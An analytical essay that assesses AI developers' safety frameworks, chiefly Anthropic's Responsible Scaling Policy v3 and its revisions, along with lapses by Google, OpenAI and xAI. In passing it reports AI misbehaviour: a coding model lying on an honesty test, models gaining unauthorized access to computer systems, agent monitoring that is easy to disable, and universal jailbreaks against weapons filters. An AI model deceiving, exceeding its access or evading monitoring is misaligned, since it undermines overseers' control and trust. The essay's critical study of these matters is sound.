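| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Kept |
| Protection against theft by states | Expected at the next safety level | Recommended to the whole industry |
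| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds, the lower at a junior researcher's work | One threshold, at a doubling of the pace of progress |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Removed without explanation |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No category of its own | New category |
| Responsible Scaling Officer, anonymous reporting by staff, yearly procedural review | Required | Kept |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | None | Public goals that do not bind the company |
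| Risk Reports | None | Every three to six months |
| Full outside review of a Risk Report | Not applicable | Required only for very capable models, and only if the public report is heavily redacted |

Anthropic gave up a set of promises about later, more dangerous models, but did not weaken any safeguard already in place. One of the promises concerned security. RAND, a research organisation, grades security by the attackers it can withstand, and its Level 4 is meant to stop state-level adversaries from stealing a model. Anthropic used to present that level as its own future standard, but now recommends it to everyone and does not promise to reach it alone.

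A model crossed the lower research threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing aims of its own. On February 10, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that confidently ruling it out was becoming difficult and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold.

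The timing looks bad, though the change saved Anthropic little work. The company had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 that same day. The change did remove its duty to argue that the risk was acceptable.

Anthropic was open about rewriting the policy but less open about the rewrite's main effect. Its announcement does not contain the word "pause" or mention the lower research threshold. In the policy's introduction, Anthropic does admit that the earlier version committed it to keeping risk acceptable whatever others did. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, was more direct in a personal post that GovAI quotes, where he called the move away from pausing the biggest change in the new version.

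### When Anthropic must still delay

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists the two situations in which the company still promises to delay. Both concern a "highly capable" model, one that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as careful as they are.

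Suppose that Anthropic and two rivals are each a few months from a highly capable model, and one rival has poor safeguards. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second does not apply because of that rival's poor safeguards. Anthropic may therefore go ahead. It describes a similar situation as likely enough to prepare for.

The appendix also does not cover a model that could help experts design a new pathogen but could not automate research. For such a model, Anthropic promises to extend its ASL-3 safeguards to more uses. GovAI notes that it is unclear whether the company would pause if it could not do even that.

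Version 3.0 did make it harder to use rivals as an excuse. If Anthropic judges that AI companies together are creating a high risk, but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. The decision also needs approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that chooses some of its directors. Anthropic also promised a "significant effort" to match any better safeguard a competitor has adopted, if it can do so at a similar cost, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

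### The argument, premise by premise

Anthropic's main premise is that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the world would be less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

One objection is that Anthropic could have kept its promise and used the 2024 exception when a careless rival appeared, which Anthropic concedes in version 3.0 "has not yet arisen". GovAI replies that a company relying on the exception would be tempted to argue that its own addition to the risk was small even when it wasn't. That is true, but the same temptation remains in version 3.0, which also lets Anthropic argue from its small addition to the risk. The improvements in version 3.0 are the published comparison and the extra approvals.

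A deeper objection is that the premise assumes a pause would not change what others do. A leading developer would sacrifice a lot by pausing, so a pause would be a believable sign that it thought the danger was serious. GovAI thinks a pause could have prompted governments to act, and that a Risk Report admitting high risk will not have the same effect if the company releases the model anyway. Anthropic can answer that governments had been slow to act on AI safety and that it might never recover the position it lost by pausing. Nobody can settle this, because no leading developer has tried a long pause on its own. Campos's earlier complaint that any company can believe it is the careful one also still applies.

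Anthropic's second premise is that the thresholds proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are out before they finish.

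This is good evidence that thresholds are a poor tool for persuading other people, but weaker evidence against acting on them. Anthropic says that when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it assumed it had and applied the safeguards, which is how a cautious rule should work. Its best reply is that this approach was practical for ASL-3 but might not be later. A company that must halt whenever it is unsure could halt for a year over a danger that does not exist.

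The next premise is that no single company can implement some safeguards on its own. Anthropic cites RAND's judgment that Level 5, the highest of RAND's security levels, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. But Anthropic moved Level 4, not Level 5, into its recommendations, and the quotation does not show that Level 4 is unattainable.

Anthropic's work since then suggests that these limits are hard to judge in advance. In May, Anthropic (2026) doubted that isolated computer networks would be feasible within one or two years. In October, it reported that it had built prototypes and planned to run some of its models in isolated environments "in the near future". That is well short of isolating the whole company, but it is faster progress than Anthropic had expected in May.

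One might also reply that nobody should build a model that nobody can protect from theft. The original promise was meant for that case. Anthropic would answer that a rival will build it anyway, which is the main premise again.

The last premise is that a company has a reason not to be honest about a model crossing a threshold if declaring it would mean a very expensive safeguard or a halt. Karnofsky described this pressure from experience, and the example above shows why even a fixed promise can fail when the company judges its own test results.

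The obvious remedy is to have an outside party assess the models, but under version 3.0 Anthropic still decides whether a model is highly capable. That decision determines whether it must delay or seek outside review. The company instead reduced what it must do after most declarations that a model has crossed a threshold. This should help with the biological thresholds, where crossing now leads to moderate duties. It will help less with automated research, where the remaining promises to delay apply.

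Anthropic deserves credit for deciding not to define the higher safety levels so loosely that it would be sure to meet them and could then claim to have kept its word. It said that such loose definitions would undermine the intended spirit of the policy.

Most of the argument depends on the claim that pausing alone would do harm. If it did no harm, ambiguous tests would be a reason to wait, and unattainable security would be a reason not to build. The evidence for the claim is Anthropic's own forecast of how rivals and governments would behave. Anthropic benefits if the forecast is true, though it may still be right. GovAI agrees that the problem is real but concludes that Anthropic should therefore be campaigning much harder for regulation. In July Anthropic published proposals for policymakers. It has since promised that by January 15, 2027 it will either propose ways for governments to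 control the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to.

### What Anthropic wrote, what staff said and what people believed

On paper, Anthropic had reserved the right to withdraw its pause commitment, as it did in February 2026. Karnofsky notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

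Staff seem to have described the policy differently in conversation. The LessWrong commenter who said that employees had told him to hold Anthropic to it had been asking whether the company had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward. Employees, he said, denied this and offered the policy as the firm commitment. He counted more than a dozen occasions on which they told him that it bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus before the Sirens. At most, he recalled, they mentioned that Anthropic would revise the policy as it learned more. They did not tell him that it depended on what rivals did, although the 2024 footnote made that exception.

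This account rests on one man's memory of private conversations. He is more believable because he exempted Karnofsky, whose statements he had found consistent. Karnofsky replied that he could not recall encountering such promises himself and had seen few specifics about who had promised what. Both accounts could be true, since the person drafting a policy doesn't hear how every colleague describes it.

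Even people who followed Anthropic closely differed a good deal in how much they had believed the commitment. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it was binding itself. GovAI says that many people appear to have read the commitment as binding and that the company failed to correct them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the revision broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. Yudkowsky says that he never believed the policy at all, and GovAI's researchers had already thought a pause unlikely.

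Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes that people misunderstood the promise, which is quite good evidence that they did. The evidence that they acted on the promise is weaker. Several commenters said that people had chosen careers partly because of it, but Karnofsky was surprised by how little detail he had seen about who had made such plans. Someone who took a job at Anthropic for this reason may not want to say so. All of this testimony comes from people in or near the field of AI safety, so it does not show what customers or legislators thought.

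### Whether an honest weak promise is better

GovAI's researchers first reacted badly to version 3.0 and then warmed to it. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and pause, which would make it lose its position; keep the promise and use the exception, with the temptation that brings; or drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures. They preferred the last because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company would not follow.

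The claim is right if Anthropic would have broken its promise to pause, and it probably would have. A company is unlikely to pause alone if its leaders think that doing so makes the world more dangerous. The 2024 exception suggests that Anthropic already held some version of this view sixteen months before it withdrew the commitment. During those months, the policy reassured people that the company would pause when it might well not have. This reassurance was the part of Anthropic's framework that came closest to compliance theater, and it ended when the company withdrew the commitment.

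But a strong promise can be useful before anyone has to keep it. Anthropic says that the old policy led it to build better filters against weapons questions, because staff had to treat them as a condition of launching a model. A Roadmap goal has less force because Anthropic can miss it and still release the model, although the company has said that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it.

GovAI's three options also omit some promises that were both honest and stronger. GovAI's researchers suggest minimum staffing for the safety goals, or board approval before the release of any model above a certain capability. Anthropic could also have promised to halt for perhaps sixty days while it published its test results and asked governments and rivals to respond. In the worked example, a developer kept its promise whenever stopping would harm it less than revising the promise. A two-month halt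 would meet that condition much more often than one with no end date.

The withdrawal could also weaken other developers' frameworks. Many of them are modeled on Anthropic's policy, and GovAI worries that their developers will copy the withdrawal without adopting the new reports. Anthropic was right to stop making a promise it did not expect to keep, but it could have replaced it with a better one. The case for the change depends largely on whether the Roadmap and the Risk Reports have been useful.

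### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic had reached version 3.4 of its framework by July 8, 2026. Version 3.1, in April, added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where the appendix does not require it. Anthropic correctly called this a clarification, since it could already pause whenever it chose. Version 3.2 did tighten the framework, by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust call for an outside review of any Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewers.

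Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Under the February rules, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" capable teams make weapons far worse than COVID-19. From May, a model had to be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, of whom there might be a few hundred in the world. That condition is harder to meet, but Anthropic also made the threshold easier to cross by lowering the required damage to a level comparable with COVID-19.

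According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic reported in August that its models may give significant uplift to relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. Under the February wording, that possible uplift might have been enough to cross the threshold, depending on how much harm the weapons could do. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to use its existing safeguards more widely and do some policy work, so the company had no great expense to avoid. Even so, version 3.0 was supposed to remove the temptation to keep models below a threshold, and within three months Anthropic had moved a threshold that its models were approaching.

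Version 3.4 redefined the threshold for automated research for the second time. A model now crosses it if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress reaches double its normal rate and automation is a plausible main cause. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double that rate, two years of progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

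Anthropic also specified that the threshold is not met when AI tools only offset a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its usual rate without the tools, and they bring it back to normal, they have doubled the pace compared with what would have happened, but research overall is no faster than before. This rule is reasonable if the danger is a runaway acceleration, but it also means that AI could be doing a large part of the research before any of the remaining promises to delay takes effect. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that its clearest tests no longer registered improvements.

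In the same version, Anthropic reduced the number of employees who see the complete Risk Report. It had promised the report to all staff with regular clearance, and had relied on them to object if the public version hid too much. It now promises the complete report to at least 200 people and a slightly redacted one to the rest. Anthropic logged and explained this change, as it did the others since February. It disclosed these four revisions much better than OpenAI disclosed its changes in April 2025.

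### What the Risk Reports revealed

Anthropic published the first Risk Report with version 3.0 in February and the second on August 14, just inside the six-month limit. The second was 186 pages long and, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), revealed an unreleased model more capable than any the company had described before. Under the old policy, the public might not have learned of this model. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also admitted that its monitoring of AI agents does not cover all of their use and is easy to disable, but it described the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version.

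Some of the reports' contents were embarrassing, such as the missing filters that The Next Web mentioned in its headline. Mowshowitz had seen little in version 3.0 that would bind the company, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, he wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of the reports, because Anthropic was disclosing alarming things that it did not have to. His one reservation was that this assumes the company is not silently leaving out the worst.

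Only an outsider with access to the unredacted report could check that. Anthropic had not judged any of its models highly capable, so its policy did not require a review of either report, but the company arranged some review anyway. METR (2026) first reviewed an unredacted report on the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6, which predated version 3.0. METR then examined the part of the February Risk Report on automated research, where Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk was very low.

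METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR was criticizing the argument, and the risk may still have been low. METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to change the public report. The episode supports both sides. Anthropic gave a critic confidential material and let it publish an unfavorable verdict, which few companies do. But the verdict came in May, more than two months after the report, and did not affect whether Anthropic could keep selling the model.

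The Trust did not request a review of the August report. Mowshowitz points out that it could have, and says that in its place he would at least request one next time. The Trust had held this power for less than four months, so it is too early to call it empty.

### How Anthropic graded its Roadmap

By late October Anthropic had closed five of the goals it set in February. Its *Previous goals* (2026) gives the original wording of each alongside the company's own assessment.

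| Goal set in February 2026 | Target date | What Anthropic recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | Completed March 29 |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Two under way by April 2 |
| Proposals for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | Counted as fulfilled on July 8 |
| Find ways around its own filters better than outside bounty hunters do | January 1, 2027 | Completed October 6, 2026 |
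| Check that its Claude models follow their published principles | October 1, 2026 | Retired October 19, with less testing than intended |

The fourth goal was demanding, and Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would succeed. It built an automated system that looks for ways around the filters on biological weapons questions, and compared it with people in bounty programmes that offered rewards for doing the same. Over eight questions and three generations of filter, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took a day or two, while the bounty programmes had taken weeks or months. Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result itself, and had not yet published the details. Still, the work makes people safer, and the public deadline may have helped to get it done.

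The record on the security projects is more mixed. One project was to simulate how the company would work under extreme security, beginning with an inventory of what it would need. Ten days before the inventory was due in May, Anthropic postponed it to September 30 so that staff could work on more general improvements. In October it said it had "broadly achieved" the project but had not concentrated on physical security. The log shows all of this, including the missed date, which is more than most companies disclose.

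The retired goal is the most worrying. Anthropic had promised to test thoroughly whether its methods would catch a misaligned model, for example by building misaligned models on purpose and checking whether its auditors noticed. It did some of this, though "not as extensively as we had intended". It had also promised to check a sample of its training material against the published principles. It did this at first but stopped doing it routinely because the check found nothing that other reviews had missed. Anthropic dropped the goal without setting a new one, though ending the routine checks may have been a sensible use of staff time.

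In late November the Roadmap had dated goals for security, preventing misuse, monitoring the company's own AI work, and policy, but none specifically for alignment. On the same page, Anthropic said AI able to automate the work of large research teams was plausible as soon as early 2027. The policy still lists alignment assessments among the things Anthropic will do for such a system. Changing the policy requires a board vote, but Anthropic has set no such requirement for changing the Roadmap.

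## Promises checked against what developers did

Anthropic keeps a public log of how it did on its Roadmap. Most AI developers' promises have no such log, so outsiders have to compare each promise with whatever the company has chosen to publish. The broadest comparison covers promises made slightly before the frameworks.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined them that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments share some elements with safety frameworks, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and publishing the results of safety tests, but they are not a framework themselves because they set no capability thresholds. Of the twelve developers METR counted as having a framework, eight had signed the commitments.

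Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company had a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. Two researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies and agreed on about three-quarters of the answers. The whole team settled the rest. A company got a point only if it had itself published evidence by the end of 2024.

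The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places.

Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated sound and images, for instance with watermarks, where they averaged 92 percent. That average is inflated because half of them made no models of that kind and still got full marks. The other half averaged 84 percent, which was still higher than the average for any other commitment.

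The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. Their average score is 17 percent in the paper's abstract and 23 percent in its results. Palantir's score alone would account for the difference, since it is zero in the paper's introduction and full marks in its table of scores. Either way, most of the companies had published nothing that earned a point.

The results on public reporting are more directly relevant to the charge of theater. All sixteen companies had described what their models could do, which also helps market the models, but only five had reported safety evaluations.

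### Why a zero is not a broken promise

Wang and colleagues did not count leaks, press reports or outside analysis. They thought this was fairer because each company then controls its own score by deciding what to publish. But a score of zero can mean that the company did nothing or that it did the work without publishing evidence of it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights.

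The companies may have broken fewer than 47 percent of their promises, because they may have kept some without showing it. They may also have broken more, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company's other conduct worked against it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child sexual exploitation.

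The low score on model weights seems to contradict the lesson from the chemical industry that companies take the most care of their own property. But the study can't confirm this, because even a careful company would say the least about security.

The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. A company that already tested its models for biological risks would have earned the point without changing its plans. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report about six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what they did differently because of it. They praise Anthropic for a web page that listed each of its commitments beside the actions it had taken. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, updated in July 2026, still does something similar.

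However, such pages need checking. Meta said that publishing material on its models' abilities and limitations met its commitment to share information. The researchers gave it no credit for this under information sharing, because they counted only what a company shared beyond its public disclosures.

### Google's late model card

Individual cases are more informative than averages because readers can compare a particular promise with a particular release. Several cases concern system cards, also called model cards, the reports developers publish alongside a model describing its abilities, test results and safeguards.

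On March 25, 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free for anyone to use but published no model card. In 2023 it had promised the White House a report on every major release more powerful than the state of the art, and Fortune (2025) wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly qualified. At the Seoul summit, Google had also agreed to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing its models.

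Google explained this by calling the release "experimental". On April 16 it published a card for the "preview" version, which was essentially the same model. The card did not mention outside testers. Twelve days later Google added that there had been some, but did not name them. This chronology comes from *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development.

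In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by PauseAI. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reports that they wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to name the outsiders who test each model. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested Gemini 2.5. But it told Time that it had shared the model with the institute only after its release in March.

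PauseAI says Google broke the first of the Seoul commitments in spirit and the eighth explicitly. The first requires a developer to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Google said it had run its own tests beforehand. If it did, publishing the model card late does not break that commitment as written. PauseAI has a stronger case on the eighth, because for five months Google did not say whether a government had tested the model, even when Fortune asked. But the commitment has no deadline, and Google did eventually answer, so I would say Google disclosed late in both cases but did not clearly breach either commitment.

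The excuse is more troubling than the delay, because a developer that can call a free, worldwide release "experimental" can put off its safety report for as long as it likes. The lawmakers' definition of deployment would prevent this.

### OpenAI's missing one

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and published no system card for it. Nolan reports that the company explained that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks.

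Whether OpenAI broke a promise depends on what "current" means in the White House commitments it signed in July 2023. The commitments applied to models more powerful than the current frontier, and listed GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. They covered GPT-4.1, which was better than GPT-4, if "current" meant July 2023, but probably not if it meant the day of each new release. When more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, which helps OpenAI's case.

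But a less capable model can be easier to misuse. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse. SplxAI earns its money from such tests, so its result needs independent confirmation. A system card would have let readers compare SplxAI's finding with OpenAI's own results. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* recounts that OpenAI built the model for developers but later added it to ChatGPT. That made the missing card matter to more people.

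### xAI's deadline and its honesty limit

xAI set itself a deadline of May 10, 2025 for replacing its draft framework with a final one. It missed the date, as the Midas Project noticed. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, quotes no explanation from the company. He adds that the draft applied only to unspecified future models "not currently in development".

The final version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), is dated August 20, 102 days late. (Gallagher's figure of six months fits a count from February, when xAI published its draft.) The delay mattered because xAI launched a major model, Grok 4, in July (Nolan, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025). At that point xAI had neither a final framework nor a draft that clearly covered the model.

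xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 about a week after its finished framework. The model lied 71.9 percent of the time on the MASK test, above the framework's limit of 50 percent. Gallagher reports that xAI thought the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. She replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with such models, because they act on a computer and don't just answer questions.

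Her reply seems right, and a company should write down an exemption for coding models before it needs one. xAI might have had a better excuse in its introduction, which says it "may utilize" the thresholds. But if that wording makes the limit optional, xAI never committed to what looks like the clearest promise in the document.

In *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, Drew treated the release as a plain violation, and I would too. Gallagher mentions no delay or penalty, but she does report that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. xAI may have worked to bring that model within the limit, though a single score can't show that.

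### What Anthropic reported about itself

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) reports three kinds of lapses that the company found when it reviewed its first year under its own policy. The company finished one set of tests three days late. It replaced some placeholder tests without being clear about how and where to record the change. In some tests, it did not use standard techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

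Anthropic said all of this posed minimal risk. It had used the three extra days to improve the tests, the replacement tests were more accurate than the placeholders, and its models were still far from the thresholds.

The first two points are convincing. The third is partly circular, because the evidence that the models were far from the thresholds came from tests that may have underestimated what the models could do. Anthropic thought the missing techniques would have raised the scores only slightly, which is plausible for the models of 2024, but the same omission would be serious for a model close to a threshold.

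Anthropic concluded that it should keep better track of its compliance and that its policy needed "more flexibility". Wanting more flexibility is reasonable after missing a date by three days for a good reason, but a company that found the rules inconvenient would reach the same conclusion, and nothing in this episode shows which explanation is right.

### Cases from 2026

On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", and this update plainly met that condition.

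When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations covered it. When asked again, Google said that it had done further evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that people had therefore been using an unannounced model for seven days.

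Her inference is reasonable but unproven. Even if she is right, Google may have kept its promise, because the wording she quotes requires the company to evaluate an update but does not require it to publish the results. Google's second answer, if true, would satisfy that requirement, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it is true.

In the same month, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex that OpenAI's framework required and, as Fortune (2026) reported, of breaking California law by doing so. OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Another case from 2026 is Anthropic's postponed security inventory.

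| Case | How I would class it | Who brought it to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, 2025 | Late | Journalists and campaigners | A fuller report in June, then the lawmakers' letter |
| OpenAI: no system card for GPT-4.1, 2025 | Disputed reading | Outside critics, though OpenAI openly confirmed it | Criticism |
| xAI: final framework, 2025 | Late | The Midas Project | Publication after 102 days |
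| xAI: Grok Code Fast 1 over the honesty limit, 2025 | Clear breach | Outsiders, from xAI's own figures | No known penalty |
| Anthropic: tests under its first policy, 2024 | Late, with some weak tests | Anthropic | A more flexible policy and better tracking |
| Google: Deep Think update, 2026 | Unverifiable | The Midas Project | No known penalty |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Disputed reading | The Midas Project | An allegation under California law |
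| Anthropic: security inventory, 2026 | Late | Anthropic | A new date |

Outsiders raised six of these eight cases, and Anthropic disclosed the other two. A simple count of lapses makes companies that report their own look worse, so these cases don't show that Anthropic is one of the worse offenders. No outsider could have noticed that it finished some tests three days late, and at least one other developer has probably done the same.

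### What outsiders can and cannot check

Outsiders can check dates, compare documents and experiment with a model after its release. Comparing two numbers was enough to show that xAI had breached its honesty limit. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which volunteers found more than 60,000 ways to get around AI models' safeguards with specially written inputs.

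Outsiders have to take a company's word for most of what happens before a release, including whether it ran a test, how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities, what it did with an unwelcome result, and how it secures its weights. They also rarely know which models the company is using internally.

Even an honest company can publish an incomplete account of its lapses, because it sometimes doesn't know about them. KQED reports that in July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face detected an intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

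An outside reviewer with access to internal records could fill some of these gaps, but such reviews have been few and narrow. The yearly review in Anthropic's policy covers only procedure. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports examined the company's arguments but did not check whether it had kept its other promises. Anthropic has said it plans to work with METR on an independent review after its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in 2026. That review will start from incidents the company has already disclosed.

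Published scorecards are easier to find, but they are not compliance reviews. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. Its title refers to companies' commitments, but its text says their practices fall short of "emerging global standards". A company can keep all its promises and still fall short of standards it never accepted. The index did improve disclosure, since five companies answered the institute's questions for the first time.

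### Whether the lapses were harmless

Anthropic's defence is that its lapse was procedural and nobody got hurt, and most of these companies could say the same. The defence has some merit, because four of the eight cases are mainly about lateness and none is known to have led to the kind of severe harm the frameworks are meant to prevent. OpenAI could add that GPT-4.1 is less useful than its stronger models to anyone looking for dangerous help.

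The defence fails for Grok Code Fast 1, because the rule in that case limited the model's behaviour, and it is also weak for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety report is most useful if it appears by release day, when a government or a large customer can still object or wait. Google's card appeared after the public had been using the model for three weeks, and the missing information about outside testers would have shown whether anyone independent had examined the model before its release.

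In most of these cases, the company that committed the lapse is also the one that judged it harmless. Google says its evaluations found the new Deep Think safe, and Anthropic says its models were far from the thresholds. Both may well be right. But the promises exist so that people don't have to rely on such assurances, and when a company breaks one and then vouches for the result, people have to rely on its word again.

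Late documents are decent evidence about how much a company cares about being checked, but poor evidence about what it would do if its tests showed that a model was dangerous. Some critics would argue that a developer that can't publish a short document on time is very unlikely to give up months of revenue. I am less sure, because staff in a hurry may neglect paperwork that they think nobody reads and still take a dangerous test result very seriously. A company with perfect paperwork may also have promised nothing difficult.

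## What developers did when a threshold was reached

The developers' strongest reply is that their frameworks have already made them do difficult things. Anthropic and OpenAI have each treated models as though they had reached a dangerous level of ability, and added safeguards that cost money and hindered some customers. If the frameworks caused this, those parts of them are not compliance theater. But a careful company, or one afraid of a scandal, might have done the same without a framework.

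### Anthropic's weapons filters

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter standard than it had applied to any earlier model. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said its policy required ASL-3 for any model that had reached the threshold or that it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it.

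According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Opus 4 clearly outperformed the company's previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on some weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not finished determining whether the model needed the Level 3 protections.

Anthropic presented the decision as a precaution, writing that its policy "allows us to err on the side of caution", but the policy constrained it more than that description suggests. Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was well below the threshold. As the company described the rule, it therefore had to apply ASL-3, hold the model back until the tests were clearer, or break its commitment.

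ASL-3 required Anthropic to make the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". The main new protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' messages and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of weapons content in real time. Anthropic wrote descriptions of forbidden, borderline and clearly harmless uses, generated artificial conversations of each kind, and trained the classifiers on them. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. They were designed to stop universal jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's protections. Anthropic reasoned that building a weapon takes long, repeated help, so a single leaked fact matters much less than a method that works every time.

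Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, hired firms to watch black markets for jailbreaks, and set up exemptions for vetted researchers. To protect the model's weights, it used more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access. A less common control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If, hypothetically, the limit were 10 megabytes a second and the weights took up one terabyte, a thief would need almost 28 hours to copy them, which would give staff time to notice. Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary. It had also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard that month.

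Anthropic's published descriptions of the burden are vague. It expected the classifiers to need a "moderate" amount of extra computing and to block some harmless requests. In February 2026 it said it had put the whole standard in place "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company".

### The forcing-function claim

In the same February announcement, Anthropic said it had hoped its policy would act as "an internal forcing function", making staff treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model. It concluded that this had worked, and gave the classifiers as its example.

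The mechanism is believable. In a growing company, a safety team has to compete with other teams for engineers. If the company can't launch its next model without a working filter, the people who want the launch have a reason to support work on the filter. Anthropic also decided, after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to prepare the protections for its next leading model before it knew whether they would be necessary, as people would if they could see a deadline coming.

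But the claim is the company's assessment of its own policy, made in a post explaining why it was replacing that policy. Another motive might have had the same result.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to adopt the security controls, because its model weights are valuable. It says that many of the controls follow best practices at other security-conscious organisations, and it would probably have adopted most of them eventually without the policy. The policy may have led it to do so sooner, and Anthropic says that the limits on outgoing data forced it to learn how data moved through its systems.

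The classifiers are better evidence. They use computing power, occasionally block paying customers' requests, and mostly protect people who aren't Anthropic's customers. Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, alongside Opus 4 and kept it under the older ASL-2 standard because its test results had improved only modestly. Fear of a scandal could still explain the classifiers, but a company worried mainly about headlines might well have put them on both models. Anthropic put them where its tests and policy called for them, so the threshold seems to have determined which model got the safeguards, though Anthropic might have added them without it.

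### OpenAI's first High rating

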